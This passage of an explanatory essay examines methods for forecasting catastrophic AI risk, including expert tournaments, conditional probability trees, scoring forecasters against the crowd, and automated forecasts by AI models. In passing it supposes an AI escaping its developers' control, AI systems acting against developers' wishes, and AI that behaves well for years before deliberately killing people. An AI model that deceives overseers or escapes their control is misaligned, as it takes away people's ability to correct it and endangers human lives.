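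Most of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. The two sides gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. So even a perfect record of forecasting AI's abilities wouldn't settle the argument. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human ability in everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median estimates of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

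The two sides' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned side gave 40%.

The two sides also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned side started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when people arrived, and was readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. In the discussion of the results, one reader said that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on such arguments because they have no precedents. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The warning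 about long arguments is fair, since every extra step can fail. But it is uncertain whether skill at short-range questions carries over to this long-range one, as the appeal to forecasting records assumes.

The project tested one group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the 5% is not an upper limit on how much disagreement a better-chosen event could resolve. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find better cruxes and invited readers to propose some. They also note that if a single question could be expected to resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

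### Conditional trees

In a related project, the institute works with AI experts to find such events. Rosenberg and colleagues describe its aim as a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. To build a tree, forecasters start with the distant claim and ask which near-term event would change its probability most. They put that event at the top, with a branch for each outcome. On each branch, they assume that outcome has occurred and look for the next most informative event.

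Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI will escape its developers' control by 2030. If one does, her estimate will rise to 22%, and if none does, it will fall to 6%. After an escape, she thinks her estimate would depend most on whether governments impose strict limits on AI by 2035. If there is no escape, she thinks it would depend most on whether AI takes over AI research by 2035.

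| What happens | Chance of this path | Risk by 2100 on this path |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes, then strict limits | 10% | 10% |
| AI escapes, no strict limits | 15% | 30% |
| No escape, AI takes over AI research | 37.5% | 10% |
| No escape, AI doesn't take over AI research | 37.5% | 2% |

Multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding the results gives back her 10%. The escape belongs at the top because it would change her estimate by six points on average (a quarter of the time by 12 points, otherwise by four). A benchmark result that moved her to 11% or 9% with equal chances would change it by only one point. A second expert can fill in the same tree with his own numbers so that the two can see where they disagree. If they agree on everything up to 2035 and differ only in the last column, they won't be able to use any event in the tree to settle who is right.

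For at least half the participants on each side of the adversarial collaboration, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues found it hard to say whether this is a lot. The example suggests it may be. Measured by the expected improvement in the expert's Brier score, the escape is only 5% as informative as the oracle. But it would change her 10% forecast by a third as much on average, 6 points compared with the oracle's 18.

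A single branch of a conditional forecast can be useful by itself. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Researchers can run that test long before anyone learns the true risk of an epidemic.

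They can't check the 1.5% so easily. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a quiet decade would favour the lower figure by only 1.1 to one. All conditional trees have this weakness. An event can show which branch the world is on, but the risk at the end of that branch is still a judgement, and forecasts on the other branches never get scored. Since each new level doubles the number of branches, a tree with ten levels has 1,024 endings, far too many for a person to consider carefully.

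### Predicting other forecasters

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One substitute is to score people on how well they predict other participants' answers, which researchers can do as soon as the tournament closes. This score might identify good judges if people who understand all the arguments can also tell how others will weigh them.

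The 2022 tournament paid bonuses to participants who accurately predicted other people's forecasts and also wrote persuasive explanations. Those who predicted best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, so by this measure the lower estimates deserve more trust.

The objection to scoring people on how well they predict the crowd's forecasts is that they can do so perfectly and still share the crowd's mistakes. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching olympiad gold by July 2025. A participant who guessed that figure exactly would have scored very well at predicting superforecasters, but would have been just as surprised as they were when AI reached gold.

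The score also depends on who is in the crowd. According to readers who discussed the report, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different mix of participants might have changed who scored well. The institute treats the method as an experiment, and the results in 2030 should show whether people who predicted the crowd's answers well were also better at predicting real events.

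### Small harms and large ones

Nobody could score a forecast of extinction after the event, so another substitute is to study smaller losses of money or life. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from them.

This is part of the idea behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that four leading AI models estimate the chance of harms of many sizes, over periods from six months to the end of the century. The largest is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Smaller ones include human-caused epidemics, cyber-attacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes. Harm can reach each threshold through deaths, illness or financial loss. For example, one threshold is 100,000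 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

If AI causes several smaller disasters by 2030, graders can see which forecasters expected them. Their implications for larger disasters depend on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a decade. If accidents ten times as deadly are about a third as common, one that kills at least 10% of humanity, about 820 million people, should happen about once every 6,600 years. If they are a tenth as common, it should happen about once every 8 million years. In either case, accidents that kill at least 10,000 people would be so rare that it could take many decades to tell which pattern was right.

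Small and large harms may also have different causes. LEAP's forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. The causes forecasters most often expected were faulty AI in critical infrastructure and cyber-attacks. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill people deliberately after years of apparent good behaviour. Data about power cuts would help little in estimating how likely that is.

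A small disaster could make a large one less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. So after the same accident, one person could raise their estimate of a large disaster because AI had proved dangerous, while another lowered theirs because governments would now act. Small harms seem most useful for testing claims about accidents and crime, where the large events are probably bigger versions of the small ones.

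### Asking AI about distant events

AIRO also relies on AI models to make its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), describes automated forecasts as a promising supplement to asking people. The models search the web, give reasons and repeat the exercise every week without fatigue. In September 2026, their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). LEAP's experts had given 2% for 2050 on a similar question.

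The institute's argument for trusting these forecasts begins with the models' scores on ForecastBench, whose questions cover much shorter periods. Relying on those scores for 2050 requires the same leap as relying on a human forecaster's short-term record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their essay on Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that such probabilities don't come from any validated model or method. A language model doesn't provide a validated method by reading the same arguments as everyone else.

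AIRO also makes conditional forecasts. Each model forecast how high the best AI would score on Epoch's capability index in March 2027. When it then assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a typical factor of 1.42. In March 2027, people can check how fast AI improved and whether the models' estimates moved as predicted. That would test whether the models are consistent, though consistent estimates could still be wrong. The results may also be hard to interpret because AIRO always uses the four highest-scoring models, so its figures may change just because a newer model has joined the group.

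In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who talked to the institute's researchers, listed things that nobody had yet shown AI forecasters could do. The first was conditional forecasting. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They planned to have a better measure within months.

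Causal forecasts estimate what an action would bring about. If the Democrats win an election during a slump, the economy may well be bad a year later even if their victory did no harm. An AI could try to separate the effect of the victory from that of the slump by making a forecast for every combination of ten such yes-or-no factors, 1,024 in all. The institute's researchers test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and measure its effect exactly, which is impossible in real politics. But a game has fixed rules that an AI may know well, so success there might not carry over to the real world.

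Forecasts of AI progress are also on the list, because both people and AI systems have done badly at them. Alexander wondered whether asking an AI to assume that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and then to judge which policies would help, could avoid this problem. That would require conditional forecasting, a skill the institute had found lacking. The failure to foresee fast progress might also come from a poor understanding of AI, which would make the policy advice worse too.

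Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. Alexander knows of one encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but those forecasts were made by people. His ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and have it forecast them. Researchers could then score decades of predictions in an afternoon. They would need to be sure that no hint of the later events remained in the training data, and that nobody had tuned the model until its answers about the past looked right. They would also have only one history to test it on. An AI trained on texts up to 1990 might correctly expect slow growth and few catastrophes for the next 35 years, but so might a much simpler forecaster that always predicts no change.
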